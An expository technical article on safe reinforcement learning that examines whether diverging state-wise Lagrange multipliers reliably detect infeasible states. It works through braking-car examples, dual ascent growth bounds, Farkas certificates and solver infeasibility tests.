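# Diverging state-dependent Lagrange multipliers as detectors of infeasible states in safe reinforcement learning

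## What is an infeasible state, and what is a state-dependent multiplier?

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of its environment, to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harm or danger, and a constraint that limits it. Many methods enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight that turns cost into a penalty on the reward. Training adjusts the multiplier together with the policy. Some methods learn a separate multiplier for every state. In an infeasible state, one from which no policy can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier keeps growing, so researchers have proposed using its size to detect infeasible states.

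Safe reinforcement learning is usually formalised as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a CMDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward and a cost for each step, and a distribution over starting states. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The cost value V_c(s) is the expected discounted sum of a policy's costs starting from state s. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a single cost of 1 at step t adds 0.99^t.

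### Averaged and state-wise constraints

The standard CMDP constraint requires the cost value, averaged over starting states, to be at or below a cost limit d. A policy can satisfy this constraint and still far exceed the limit from some starting states. For example, if two starting states are equally likely and a policy has cost values of 0 and 18 from them, the average is 9, which satisfies a limit of 10.

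Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, found the same thing in trained policies. They used two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, in which the robot collects bonuses among obstacles and may take dangerous actions on at most 10% of its steps. With γ = 0.99, that rate corresponds to d = 10. On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian, a common method with an averaged constraint, finished training at a dangerous-action rate of 9.8%, just inside the limit, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded it. Their own algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic, imposes the constraint on each starting state. It exceeded the limit in 8 of 100 episodes and earned less reward (7.5 against 11.0). Its average dangerous-action rate was also lower, about 6%, so the improvement comes partly from a more cautious policy overall and only partly from a more even spread of risk.

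A state-wise constraint requires V_c(s) ≤ d for every starting state. Any policy that meets it also meets the averaged constraint, since the average of values that are at most d is also at most d. But a policy can meet the averaged constraint and still exceed d from some starting states, as the two-state example shows.

The idea predates Feasible Actor-Critic. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, wanted robots to maintain a minimum level of performance from moment to moment, because a walking robot whose speed fluctuates can meet a minimum on average and still be useless. They also noticed that this requirement cannot be met in every state. For example, a pendulum that has not yet swung up cannot achieve high reward, whatever the controller does. Since a state-wise constraint can be impossible to satisfy in some states and easy in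 others, a method that uses one needs a way to distinguish them.

### Feasible and infeasible states

Consider a car travelling at v metres per second, D metres from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by at most 5 m/s². The task is to avoid a collision while braking as little as possible. Under full braking the car takes v/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres. It can stop in time only if D ≥ v²/10. (Ma and colleagues use this example; the caption of their opening figure prints the inequality reversed, and their appendix has it the right way round.)

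| Speed v (m/s) | Distance D (m) | Stopping distance v²/10 (m) | Result of full braking | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | stops with 1.5 m left | feasible |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | stops with 2 m left | feasible |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | hits at about 4.5 m/s | infeasible |
| 20 | 45 | 40 | stops with 5 m left | feasible |
| 20 | 35 | 40 | hits at about 7.1 m/s | infeasible |

At 10 m/s and 8 m, the car has not touched anything and still satisfies the constraint, but it will break it within two seconds under any policy. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) call a state safe if it meets the constraint now. A state belongs to the largest feasible set only if some policy can keep meeting the constraint forever from that state.

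A state is infeasible if every policy violates the constraint from it, and feasible otherwise. The feasible region is the set of all feasible states. The environment, the constraint and the limits on the controls determine this region, and training cannot change it. For the cost-value constraint, the least violation δ(s) is the smallest value of V_c(s) − d that any policy can reach. It is positive exactly when s is infeasible.

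Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which that policy satisfies the constraint. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The state with v = 20 and D = 45 is therefore outside this driver's region but inside the feasible region. A crash from that state isn't evidence that the state is infeasible, because harder braking would have prevented it. Much of the difficulty in detecting infeasible states comes from this difference between the two regions, because during training a learner observes only what its current policy does.

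Ma and colleagues trained a braking policy under an averaged constraint, drawing starting states uniformly from the true feasible region, where the car can stop in time from every state. They then tested the policy from 10,000 starting points on a grid of speeds and distances. The set of starts without a collision poorly matched the feasible region defined by v²/10.

### One policy can be safe throughout the feasible region

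The definition of feasibility allows a different rescuing policy for each state, but a single policy can rescue every feasible state. In the braking task, full braking is such a policy because it gives the shortest stop from every speed and distance. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this policy to compute the exact boundary in its version of the task, which has a limit of 10 m/s².

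The general argument is the one behind dynamic programming. Write C(s) for the lowest cost value that any policy can reach from s. It satisfies

C(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + γ · (expected value of C at the next state) ].

The bracket depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached s or where the episode began. So a single policy that takes the minimising action in every state achieves C(s) from every starting state s. If any policy can satisfy the constraint from s, then C(s) ≤ d, and this cost-minimising policy satisfies it too. Its feasible region is therefore the whole feasible region, and δ(s) is C(s) − d.

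Yu and colleagues give the corresponding equation for the worst constraint value along a trajectory. They point out that a purely safe policy gives up reward by taking the safest action even where there is no danger, like a car that always brakes fully and so never gets anywhere. A policy must take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible region, and deep inside the region it is free to pursue reward. They aim, as does *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for one policy that earns as much reward as it can while its own feasible region equals the largest possible one.

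The constraints of different feasible states therefore never conflict as long as the learner can represent the cost-minimising policy, so an exact solver would never have to violate one to satisfy another.

### Two meanings of "infeasible"

Researchers define an infeasible state as one from which every policy violates the constraint, but they differ on which constraint. Yang and colleagues complain that the terminology is inconsistent.

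For Ma and colleagues, the constraint is a limit on expected discounted cost, so a state is infeasible if V_c(s) > d under every policy. For Yu and colleagues, it is a hard condition on states, h(s) ≤ 0, that must hold at every future step (for the car, h = −D). Their safety value V_h(s) is the largest value of h along the trajectory from s, and a state is infeasible if even the best policy leaves V_h(s) above zero. Under full braking, the car's safety value is v²/10 − D, assuming the motion can continue past the obstacle. At 20 m/s, this gives +5 at a distance of 35 m and −5 at 45 m. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this usage to control theory, where engineers compute the set of states from which a system may end in failure despite the best control. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent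 Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still defines feasibility by this safety value, maximising return in feasible states and minimising the size of the violation in infeasible ones.

A state can be feasible under one definition and infeasible under the other. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 35 m from an obstacle, full braking delays the impact for as long as possible, to about step 26. The cost value is then 0.99^26, or roughly 0.77. With a limit of d = 0.5, the state is infeasible under both definitions. With d = 1, it is feasible under the definition of Ma and colleagues, even though the car is certain to crash.

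If the cost is 1 in exactly the states that break the hard condition, a state that is feasible under the hard condition has a cost value of zero and so meets any limit. The hard-constraint region therefore lies inside the cost-limit region. The two regions coincide when the limit d is 0 and the environment is deterministic. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* to treat a cost value with a zero limit as a hard constraint.

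If every action carries a small probability of an accident, no state is feasible under a condition that must hold with certainty, while a positive cost limit may still be easy to meet. Intermediate formulations bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues note that this probability is never larger than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a limit on expected visits also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a suitably chosen cumulative cost, up to an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. It also stresses that the converse does not hold, so a state can fail the cumulative test and still pass the probabilistic one.

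A claim that a method finds infeasible states therefore has to come with its constraint and, for costs, its limit.

### From one multiplier to one per state

With an averaged constraint, the Lagrangian combines reward and constraint in a single expression:

L(π, λ) = −(average reward value) + λ · (average cost value − d).

Training changes the policy π to lower L and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to raise it. The multiplier sets how heavily L penalizes cost. It rises while the average cost is over the limit, which gives the policy more to gain from avoiding cost, and falls once the average is below the limit.

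Zhang and colleagues observe that a single multiplier for all states tends to leave the policy too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is much. It also cannot locate infeasible states. If a tenth of the starting states are infeasible and the rest are far below the limit, the average over all of them may well satisfy the limit, and the multiplier settles at an ordinary finite value. If the average cannot satisfy the limit, the multiplier grows, but it does not show which states are responsible.

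A state-wise constraint has a multiplier λ(s) for each starting state. The Lagrangian becomes an average, over starting states, of

−(reward value from s) + λ(s) · (V_c(s) − d).

At an optimum, under standard regularity conditions, V_c(s) ≤ d, λ(s) ≥ 0, and λ(s) · (V_c(s) − d) = 0 for every s. The last condition, called complementary slackness, means that the multiplier can be positive only where the constraint is tight, that is, where V_c(s) = d. Ma and colleagues list two cases, a zero multiplier where V_c(s) < d and a positive multiplier where V_c(s) = d. They omit the borderline case in which the multiplier is zero and V_c(s) = d, as happens when the policy with the highest reward would land exactly on the limit even without the constraint.

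A variant of the braking task, with the condition V_h(s) ≤ 0 in place of the cost limit, illustrates the three cases. Suppose passenger comfort makes steady braking at 2 m/s² the most rewarding choice. From 10 m/s, the car then stops in 25 m. At a distance of 40 m, this choice already satisfies the constraint, so the multiplier is zero. At 15 m, the car must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more, so reward and safety conflict. The multiplier is then positive and measures the rate at which reward would increase if the constraint were relaxed slightly. At 8 m, no policy satisfies the constraint, so there is no constrained optimum to which complementary slackness could apply.

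Algorithms approach the optimal multipliers by dual ascent. After each change to the policy, the update for state s is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(V_c(s) − d)),

where α is a small step size and the maximum keeps the multiplier from going negative. With d = 10 and α = 0.1, a cost value of 14 raises the multiplier by 0.4. If the heavier penalty then brings the cost value down to 9, the next update lowers the multiplier by 0.1. In a feasible state, rises and falls of this kind can settle into a balance. In an infeasible state V_c(s) − d is positive under every policy, so every update is a rise.

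A car's speed and distance vary continuously, so no program can store a separate multiplier for every state. Bohez and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, train a neural network, called a multiplier network, that takes in the state and outputs λ(s). They assume that nearby states need similar multipliers. Ma and colleagues also use the output to tell feasible states from infeasible ones, treating very large values as a sign of infeasibility. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) has since adopted this scheme for motion planning in autonomous driving.

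## Why does the multiplier grow without bound where no policy is safe?

Ma and colleagues state as a corollary that if s is infeasible, dual ascent drives λ(s) to infinity. Their two-sentence proof relies on every update increasing λ(s). That isn't quite enough, because positive steps can shrink and add up to a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. The proof also uses the gradient of a multiplier network, where an update for one state also changes other states' multipliers. For exact multipliers, with one stored number per state, a short, complete proof also shows how fast λ(s) grows.

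### Upper and lower bounds on the growth

Let s be an infeasible state with least violation δ(s) > 0. Whatever the current policy, V_c(s) − d is at least δ(s), so every update adds at least αδ(s), and after k updates

λ_k ≥ λ_0 + kαδ(s).

This bound doesn't depend on training going well. It holds for a random policy as much as for a good one.

An upper bound does need a good policy, since a bad one can violate the constraint by far more than δ(s) and push the multiplier up faster. Suppose that after each change of λ the learner finds the policy π that minimises the Lagrangian for s, which is −V(s) + λ(V_c(s) − d), where V(s) is the reward value. Compare π with the cost-minimising policy, whose violation is exactly δ(s). Since π is the minimiser, its Lagrangian is no larger:

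−V(s) under π + λ · (violation under π) ≤ −V(s) under the cost-minimising policy + λδ(s).

Let R be the range of the return, the gap between the largest and the smallest reward value that any policy can get from s. Rearranging and dividing by λ gives

violation under π ≤ δ(s) + R/λ.

Each update then adds between αδ(s) and α(δ(s) + R/λ) to λ. As λ grows, R/λ approaches zero, so the increase per update approaches αδ(s). Because λ grows at least linearly, the extra terms αR/λ add up to at most about (R/δ(s)) · ln k over k updates, which is negligible compared with k.

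If there are finitely many states and actions, the extra terms eventually become zero. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so some gap g separates the lowest cost value from the next lowest. Once λ exceeds R/g, the minimising policy has the lowest possible cost, and every later update adds exactly αδ(s).

The argument still holds when a learner trains a single policy for all starting states, as is usual. If s has probability p(s) of being the starting state, the same comparison, summed over starting states, bounds the violation at s by δ(s) + R/(p(s)λ(s)), where R is now the largest range over all starting states. This works because one policy minimises cost from every starting state. The multiplier's slope is unchanged, but it may take longer to settle at states that are rarely starting points.

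For the car in the previous section, travelling at 20 m/s and 35 m from an obstacle, the lowest achievable cost value is about 0.77. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 by δ(s) = 0.27. With α = 0.1, the multiplier therefore rises by at least 0.027 per update and passes 10 within about 370 updates.

Linear growth also assumes a constant step size. The convergence theorem of Yu and colleagues requires step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. The multiplier of an infeasible state still diverges, but in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. With steps of α/k, that sum grows only logarithmically in k.

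### The braking task as a single decision

A one-decision version of the braking task makes every quantity explicit. The driver chooses a constant deceleration a between 0 and 5 m/s² and holds it until the car stops. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), so the car avoids a collision if v² − 2aD ≤ 0. Among the safe choices the driver wants the gentlest, the one with the smallest a². The Lagrangian is

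a² + λ(v² − 2aD).

For a given λ, the minimising deceleration is a = λD, capped at 5. The constraint is tight at a = v²/(2D), so in a feasible state the multiplier that produces this deceleration is λ* = v²/(2D²).

At v = 10 and D = 20, λ* is 0.125 and the driver brakes at 2.5 m/s². At D = 10, λ* is 0.5 and the driver needs the full 5 m/s², so this state is on the boundary of the feasible region. At D = 8, the smallest possible violation, reached under full braking, is v² − 2aD = 100 − 80 = 20. The table shows dual ascent from λ = 0 with α = 0.001.

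| Distance D (m) | Least violation | λ after 1 update | after 10 | after 100 | after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none (feasible) | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | none (on the boundary) | 0.100 | 0.446 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 9.9 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.453 | 0.584 | 1.484 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.583 | 2.390 | 20.390 |

At D = 8 the multiplier climbs quickly at first, because the driver isn't yet braking fully and the violation is well above 20. At the 12th update λ passes 5/8 = 0.625, the deceleration reaches its limit of 5, and the violation stays at 20 from then on. Every later update adds 0.02, so the multiplier follows the line 0.39 + 0.02k exactly.

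The car at 9.9 m is just as certain to crash, but it violates the constraint only slightly. Its multiplier grows by 0.001 per update, so after 100 updates it is hard to distinguish from that of the boundary state. The size of a multiplier therefore depends on both how badly the best policy must violate the constraint and how long training has run.

The multiplier's size also depends on the constraint's units. If the constraint for the same car is written in metres, as v²/(2a) − D ≤ 0, the least violation at D = 8 is 2 instead of 20, and with the same α the multiplier eventually grows ten times more slowly.

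### A dual function with no maximum

The same result has a second form that connects it to the rest of optimisation theory. For a fixed state s, the dual function G(λ) is the smallest value that the Lagrangian takes over all policies:

G(λ) = min over policies of [ −V(s) + λ(V_c(s) − d) ].

Wherever G has a slope, that slope is the violation of the minimising policy, so dual ascent is ordinary hill climbing on G.

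In a feasible state G cannot rise forever. Take any policy that satisfies the constraint from s. Its violation is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at most −V(s) for every λ, and G(λ), being a minimum, is no higher. (G may still approach its ceiling without ever reaching it, in which case the multiplier of a feasible state grows too.)

In an infeasible state every policy has a violation of at least δ(s) and a reward value of at most some V_max, so

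G(λ) ≥ −V_max + λδ(s).

The right-hand side is a constant plus δ(s)λ, so it grows without bound as λ increases. G therefore has no maximum for dual ascent to converge to. Inserting the cost-minimising policy gives an upper bound on G with the same slope, so G lies between two parallel lines at most R apart. Neither bound requires the problem to be convex.

In the braking task at D = 20, G peaks at λ = 0.125 with a value of 6.25, the smallest safe value of a² (a = 2.5). At D = 10, G rises to 25 at λ = 0.5 and stays flat, so every larger multiplier is also optimal. At D = 8, G is 100λ − 64λ² up to λ = 0.625 and 25 + 20λ after that, so it grows without bound.

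Ma et al. and Yu et al. both aim to impose the constraint only on feasible starting states. Nobody knows the feasible region in advance, so their algorithms impose the constraint on every starting state. The multipliers that diverge belong to the constraints on infeasible starting states, which the intended problem would have left out.

Yu and colleagues point out that as λ(s) grows, the reward loses its weight in the Lagrangian at s, so from infeasible states the policy ends up minimising only the violation. To keep the Lagrangian finite, they cap the multiplier at λ_max, and they prove that the solution approaches that of the intended problem as the cap goes to infinity. The bound above gives a rate for a single starting state, where a multiplier at the cap keeps the violation within R/λ_max of the least possible.

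### Farkas' lemma and the unbounded ray

In a linear program the objective and the constraints are all linear, and there an unbounded dual has an exact interpretation. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, use a small example that includes the constraints

x₀ + 2x₁ ≤ 2, 3x₀ + x₁ ≤ 2, x₀ + x₁ ≥ 2.

Each of these constraints can be satisfied on its own, but no point satisfies all three. Adding twice the first to the second gives 5x₀ + 5x₁ ≤ 6, which contradicts five times the third, 5x₀ + 5x₁ ≥ 10. The weights 2, 1 and 5 are a certificate of infeasibility, because anyone can use them to confirm the contradiction with simple arithmetic, without solving the problem or trusting the solver.

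Farkas' lemma guarantees that a certificate of this kind exists whenever a linear program is infeasible. For the standard form, with constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0, Applegate and colleagues state the lemma as follows: a feasible x exists exactly when no vector y satisfies both Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0. If such a y exists, any feasible x would have to satisfy yᵀAx = bᵀy, which is impossible because the left side is non-negative and the right side is negative.

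A certificate y also gives a direction, −y, in which the dual problem is unbounded. The dual of the standard form maximises bᵀu subject to Aᵀu ≤ c, where c here holds the coefficients of the primal objective and u holds the multipliers. Moving from any allowed u along −y never breaks a dual constraint, and it increases bᵀu at a constant rate. This direction is called an unbounded dual ray, and a diverging multiplier moves along it.

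Constrained decision problems with finitely many states and actions are linear programs in disguise. Let x(s′, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s′ when it starts from s. These numbers are non-negative, and they satisfy one balance equation for each state s′:

total visits to s′ − γ · (expected arrivals at s′ from all states) = 1 if s′ is the starting state, and 0 otherwise.

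The cost constraint also requires the sum of c(s′, a) · x(s′, a) to be at most d. The state s is feasible exactly when some x satisfies all of these constraints.

The certificate for an infeasible s consists of the lowest cost values C(s′) from the previous section. Give the cost constraint the weight 1 and the balance equation of each state s′ the weight −C(s′), and add everything up. Each x(s′, a) then has the coefficient

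c(s′, a) + γ · (expected value of C at the next state) − C(s′).

This expression is never negative, because C(s′) is the minimum of the first two terms over all actions. The left side of the sum is therefore at least zero, while the right side is d − C(s) = −δ(s). If δ(s) is positive, the right side is negative, so no policy can satisfy all the lines together. Along the corresponding dual ray, each unit increase in λ(s) raises the dual objective by δ(s), the same slope as in the previous argument.

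A lower bound on the lowest costs is enough for the certificate. Suppose that, for every state s′ and action a, a function W satisfies W(s′) ≤ c(s′, a) + γ times the expected value of W at the next state. Then W is a lower bound on the cost of every policy, so W(s) > d proves that s is infeasible. Checking the inequality requires knowledge of every action in every state that the system could reach, whereas a rising multiplier depends only on the costs of the policies that the learner happened to have during training.

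Infeasibility is easier to locate in this setting than in general. In the example with three constraints, no single constraint causes the infeasibility, and the certificate identifies a group of conflicting constraints. The state-wise constraints of reinforcement learning can't conflict in this way when each state has one cost limit, because one policy satisfies all the feasible ones. If a state has two limits, say on collisions and on energy, a policy may be able to meet either one but not both together, and then the pair of multipliers grows.

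### What solvers check instead of size

Researchers in numerical optimisation studied how to recognise infeasibility from diverging multipliers before the question arose in reinforcement learning, and they advise against relying on the multipliers' size. *Infeasibility Detection in the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Convex Optimization* (Banjac, Goulart and colleagues, 2019) studies ADMM, a popular algorithm that splits a problem into two easier parts and uses multipliers to make the parts agree. On infeasible problems, some of its iterates diverge. The paper gives three reasons why stopping when the iterates become large is unreliable: the threshold must be very high to avoid false alarms, divergence is very slow in practice, and a large iterate suggests infeasibility but does not prove it.

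The test uses the differences between successive iterates, which always converge. If the limit for the multipliers is not zero, the problem is infeasible and the limit is a certificate of infeasibility. For example, suppose x₁ + x₂ must equal 0 while x₁ and x₂ must each be at least 1. The multiplier differences converge to 2/3 for the constraint on the sum and −2/3 for each of the other two. Adding the three constrained quantities with these weights gives zero for every x₁ and x₂, but the constraints require the total to be at most −4/3. OSQP, an open-source solver for quadratic programs, uses this test.

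The solver has to check each candidate against the certificate conditions. Banjac and colleagues warn that the differences can repeat for many iterations before reaching their limit, so a repeated value may not be a certificate.

Applegate and colleagues prove corresponding results for the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates between a step in the original variables and a step in the multipliers, and so is similar in form to training a policy and its multipliers together. If a linear program is infeasible but its dual is feasible, the original variables converge and the multipliers diverge along a fixed ray, growing in proportion to the number of iterations. The step along this ray is a certificate of infeasibility, and in the limit it is nonzero exactly when the linear program is infeasible.

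They compare three estimates of this limiting step: the latest difference between iterates, the latest iterate divided by the number of iterations k, and a suitably scaled average of all iterates. In general, the error of the first shrinks like 1/√k and the error of the other two like 1/k. But once the algorithm has settled which variables are at their bounds, the differences converge geometrically, while the other two still improve only like 1/k. In their experiments, some problems took too long to reach that stage, so they recommend checking all three.

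The braking example at D = 8 shows the same pattern. After the 12th update, the deceleration stays at its limit and the multiplier grows by exactly 0.02 per update. The multiplier divided by k is 0.0239 after 100 updates and 0.0204 after 1,000. Both values are above 0.02 because the multiplier grew faster in the early updates.

In reinforcement learning, the difference between successive multipliers, divided by α, is V_c(s) − d under the current policy. As long as the multiplier never hits zero, it equals its starting value plus α times the sum of these violations over training. Neither quantity is a certificate of infeasibility, because a learner without a model of its environment has nothing to check a violation against, whereas a linear program solver can check a candidate certificate against the known constraints.

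Certificates can be found quickly when the constraints are known. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) studies how to compute which states a system can reach, and uses the iterates of ADMM to build a certificate that is exact to machine precision and needs no user-chosen tolerance. For many of its problems, one iteration is enough to produce a certificate.

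In a harder case, no point satisfies the constraints but some points come arbitrarily close. Banjac and colleagues give an example in which one condition requires x₁ = 0 and another requires the product of x₁ and x₂ to be at least 1. A small enough x₁ and a large enough x₂ make the violation as small as one likes, but never zero. The differences then converge to zero, no certificate exists, and an arbitrarily small change to the problem can make it feasible or clearly infeasible. The counterpart for a state would be that every policy violates the constraint, but some violate it by arbitrarily little. The two-sentence proof of Ma and colleagues would fail here even for exact multipliers. This case can't occur with finitely many states and actions, because some policy then attains the least cost.

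### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared constraint violation to the ordinary Lagrangian, which usually makes the multipliers converge more steadily. For an inequality constraint, the multiplier update has the same form as dual ascent, with the penalty weight as the step size. The penalty doesn't stop the multipliers from growing when the problem is infeasible. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (Dai and Zhang, 2021) shows that for infeasible convex problems the multipliers are unbounded, while the violation converges to its smallest possible value.

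Each iteration of an augmented Lagrangian method is equivalent to maximising the dual function minus a penalty for moving far from the current multipliers. This step is well defined even when the dual function has no maximum. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) show in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* that, while the multipliers diverge, the original variables converge under mild conditions to solutions of the closest feasible problem, which optimises the objective among the points with the smallest sum of squared violations. In the braking task at D = 8, the closest feasible problem allows a violation of 20, and its only solution is full braking. For a finite decision problem with one infeasible starting state, the solutions are the policies with the highest reward among those with the lowest cost. Plain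 dual ascent with exact minimisation picks the same policies once λ is large enough.

Andrews and colleagues describe earlier methods that avoid the divergence by confining the multipliers to a bounded set and increasing the penalty weight without limit instead. The multipliers then matter less and less, and the growing penalty makes each subproblem harder to solve accurately. The size of a multiplier also no longer indicates infeasibility, because the bound limits it in every state.

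All of these guarantees for solvers depend on convexity. *Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Curtis, Gould and colleagues, 2014) gives a weaker guarantee for nonconvex problems. If its algorithm can't satisfy the constraints, it reduces the violation instead and stops at a stationary point, where no small change reduces the violation further. The problem is then locally infeasible, but a point that satisfies every constraint may exist elsewhere. Training a policy network is a nonconvex problem. A policy stuck at such a stationary point keeps a positive violation at s, and the multiplier rises there just as it would if s were infeasible.

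## Does a growing multiplier always mean that the state is infeasible?

According to Ma and colleagues' corollary, the multiplier diverges if a state is infeasible. Detection needs the converse, that a state is infeasible if its multiplier diverges. They include the converse in a table that matches zero multipliers with the inside of the feasible region, finite ones with its boundary and infinite ones with the infeasible region, but they don't prove it. The converse is false in general, even when each state's multiplier is stored separately and exactly.

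### Feasible states with no room to spare

The multiplier of a state s can't diverge if the learner minimises the Lagrangian exactly and some policy is strictly safe from s, meaning that its cost value is d − m for some m > 0. The minimising policy then violates the constraint by at most R/λ − m, where R is the range of the return, so once λ exceeds R/m the violation is negative and the next update lowers λ. With d = 10 and R = 100, a state whose lowest cost value is 8 has m = 2, and its multiplier falls whenever it is above 50. If the lowest cost value is 9.9, m is 0.1 and the multiplier may climb to 1,000 before it has to fall.

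In optimisation theory, Slater's condition is the requirement that a strictly safe point exists. For convex problems, *A Unified Study of Necessary and Sufficient Optimality Conditions* (2020) gives the standard result that the optimum has a finite multiplier when this condition holds.

On the boundary of the feasible region m is zero, and a finite multiplier may not exist. A simple example is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0. As a driving task, let x be a car's offset from the centre of its lane. The reward increases as the car drifts left (negative x), the cost is x², and the limit is zero. Driving along the centre satisfies the constraint, so the state is feasible, but no offset has a cost below zero. The Lagrangian x + λx² is smallest at x = −1/(2λ), where the violation is 1/(4λ²), so the update is

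λ ← λ + α/(4λ²).

The violation never reaches zero, so λ keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Each update adds about 3α/4 to λ³, so after k updates λ is roughly the cube root of 3αk/4.

Changing the constraint to x² ≤ −0.01 makes the problem infeasible. Every x then violates the constraint by at least 0.01, and the multiplier grows linearly in the long run. The table compares the two problems, with λ starting at 1 and α = 1.

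| Updates | λ for x² ≤ 0 (feasible) | λ for x² ≤ −0.01 (infeasible) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 4.26 | 4.91 |
| 1,000 | 9.10 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 19.6 | 107.7 |

After 100 updates, the two multipliers are close together. After 10,000, the multiplier for the infeasible problem is more than five times as large as the other, but a threshold of 15 would label both problems infeasible.

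*Lagrange and Wolf Dualities in Nonholonomic Optimization* (2015) uses the feasible problem to show that the duality gap can be zero without Slater's condition. The dual function, −1/(4λ), approaches the optimal value of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. Ma and colleagues assume a zero duality gap when they derive the zero and finite rows of their table, but the example shows that this assumption doesn't guarantee a finite multiplier. They assume Slater's condition only in a later theorem that compares rewards.

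A feasible state without a strictly safe policy can still have a finite multiplier. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that linear constraints don't need Slater's condition. In the one-decision braking task at 10 m/s and 10 m, the constraint is linear in the deceleration, and the multiplier stopped at 0.5 although only full braking is safe. With finitely many states and actions, the minimising policy has the lowest possible cost once λ is large enough, so a feasible state's multiplier also stops rising. The shape of the cost matters too, because a cost of |x| instead of x² in the lane task would make the best offset exactly zero for every λ above 1.

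Even then, if no policy is strictly safe, there is either no optimal multiplier or no largest one. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) states that the set of multipliers at a solution is non-empty and bounded exactly when a regularity condition called MFCQ holds. For convex inequality constraints, MFCQ amounts to Slater's condition, which here requires a strictly safe policy. At 10 m/s and 10 m, every value from 0.5 upwards is optimal, so if an overestimated cost pushes the multiplier to 3, accurate updates leave it there.

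In a feasible state, however, the violation is at most R/λ, so each update adds at most about 2αR to λ². Over k updates, the multiplier therefore grows no faster than about √(2αRk), whereas the multiplier of an infeasible state grows in proportion to k.

### A cost limit of zero

Researchers often express a hard safety condition as a non-negative cost with a limit of zero. Then d = 0, and V_c(s) − d equals V_c(s), which is never negative. No policy can bring V_c(s) below the limit, so no update can lower any multiplier.

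Suppose that a feasible state's cost value averages 5 over the first 200 updates and is zero afterwards. With α = 0.01, its multiplier rises to 10 and stays there. The lowest possible cost value for the car at 20 m/s and 35 m from an obstacle is 0.77. If the car brakes fully from the first update on, the multiplier of its state rises by 0.0077 per update and needs about 1,300 updates to reach 10. Until then, the feasible state has the larger multiplier, although the car is certain to crash.

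Randomness in the policy can also make the multiplier grow at a feasible state. If exploration keeps the cost value there at 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01α per update for as long as training lasts.

Zhang and colleagues use this setup in their theory. To prove that the multipliers converge, they measure the distance to an optimal multiplier function, which they assume exists. Slater's condition can't guarantee that here, and no such function exists if any starting state is infeasible. In their experiments, they raise the limit to 0.1 "to prevent overly conservative policies".

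The higher limit lets multipliers fall, but slowly. A policy with zero cost lowers λ(s) by only 0.1 times the step size per update, so undoing one update made at a cost value of 10 takes 99 updates at zero cost. The higher limit also makes some previously infeasible states feasible. With γ = 0.99, a single unavoidable violation 230 steps ahead has a discounted cost of 0.099, which is within the limit.

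Experiments by Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit this account. With a limit of zero, Feasible Actor-Critic generally gave up reward to keep costs low. PPO-Lagrangian had few violations at this limit but earned almost no reward. Their own method, RESPO, learns the probability that even the safest policy will reach a violation, and uses it to scale down the multiplier update. When they made RESPO learn this probability too slowly, reward fell, and they suggest that the multiplier had become very large in the meantime.

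Every state is infeasible when the limit is below zero. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that PPO-Lagrangian behaved no differently with negative limits than with a limit of zero. This is plausible if its multiplier can't fall in either case, but the experiment used a single multiplier for all states.

### Late learning and policies that get stuck

When the cost limit is positive, multipliers can fall, but they still depend on earlier training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the usual update as integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors and tends to oscillate. In their experiments, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart. A multiplier with this lag peaks just as the cost comes back down to its limit, so it gives the strongest sign of infeasibility when the policy has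 just become safe.

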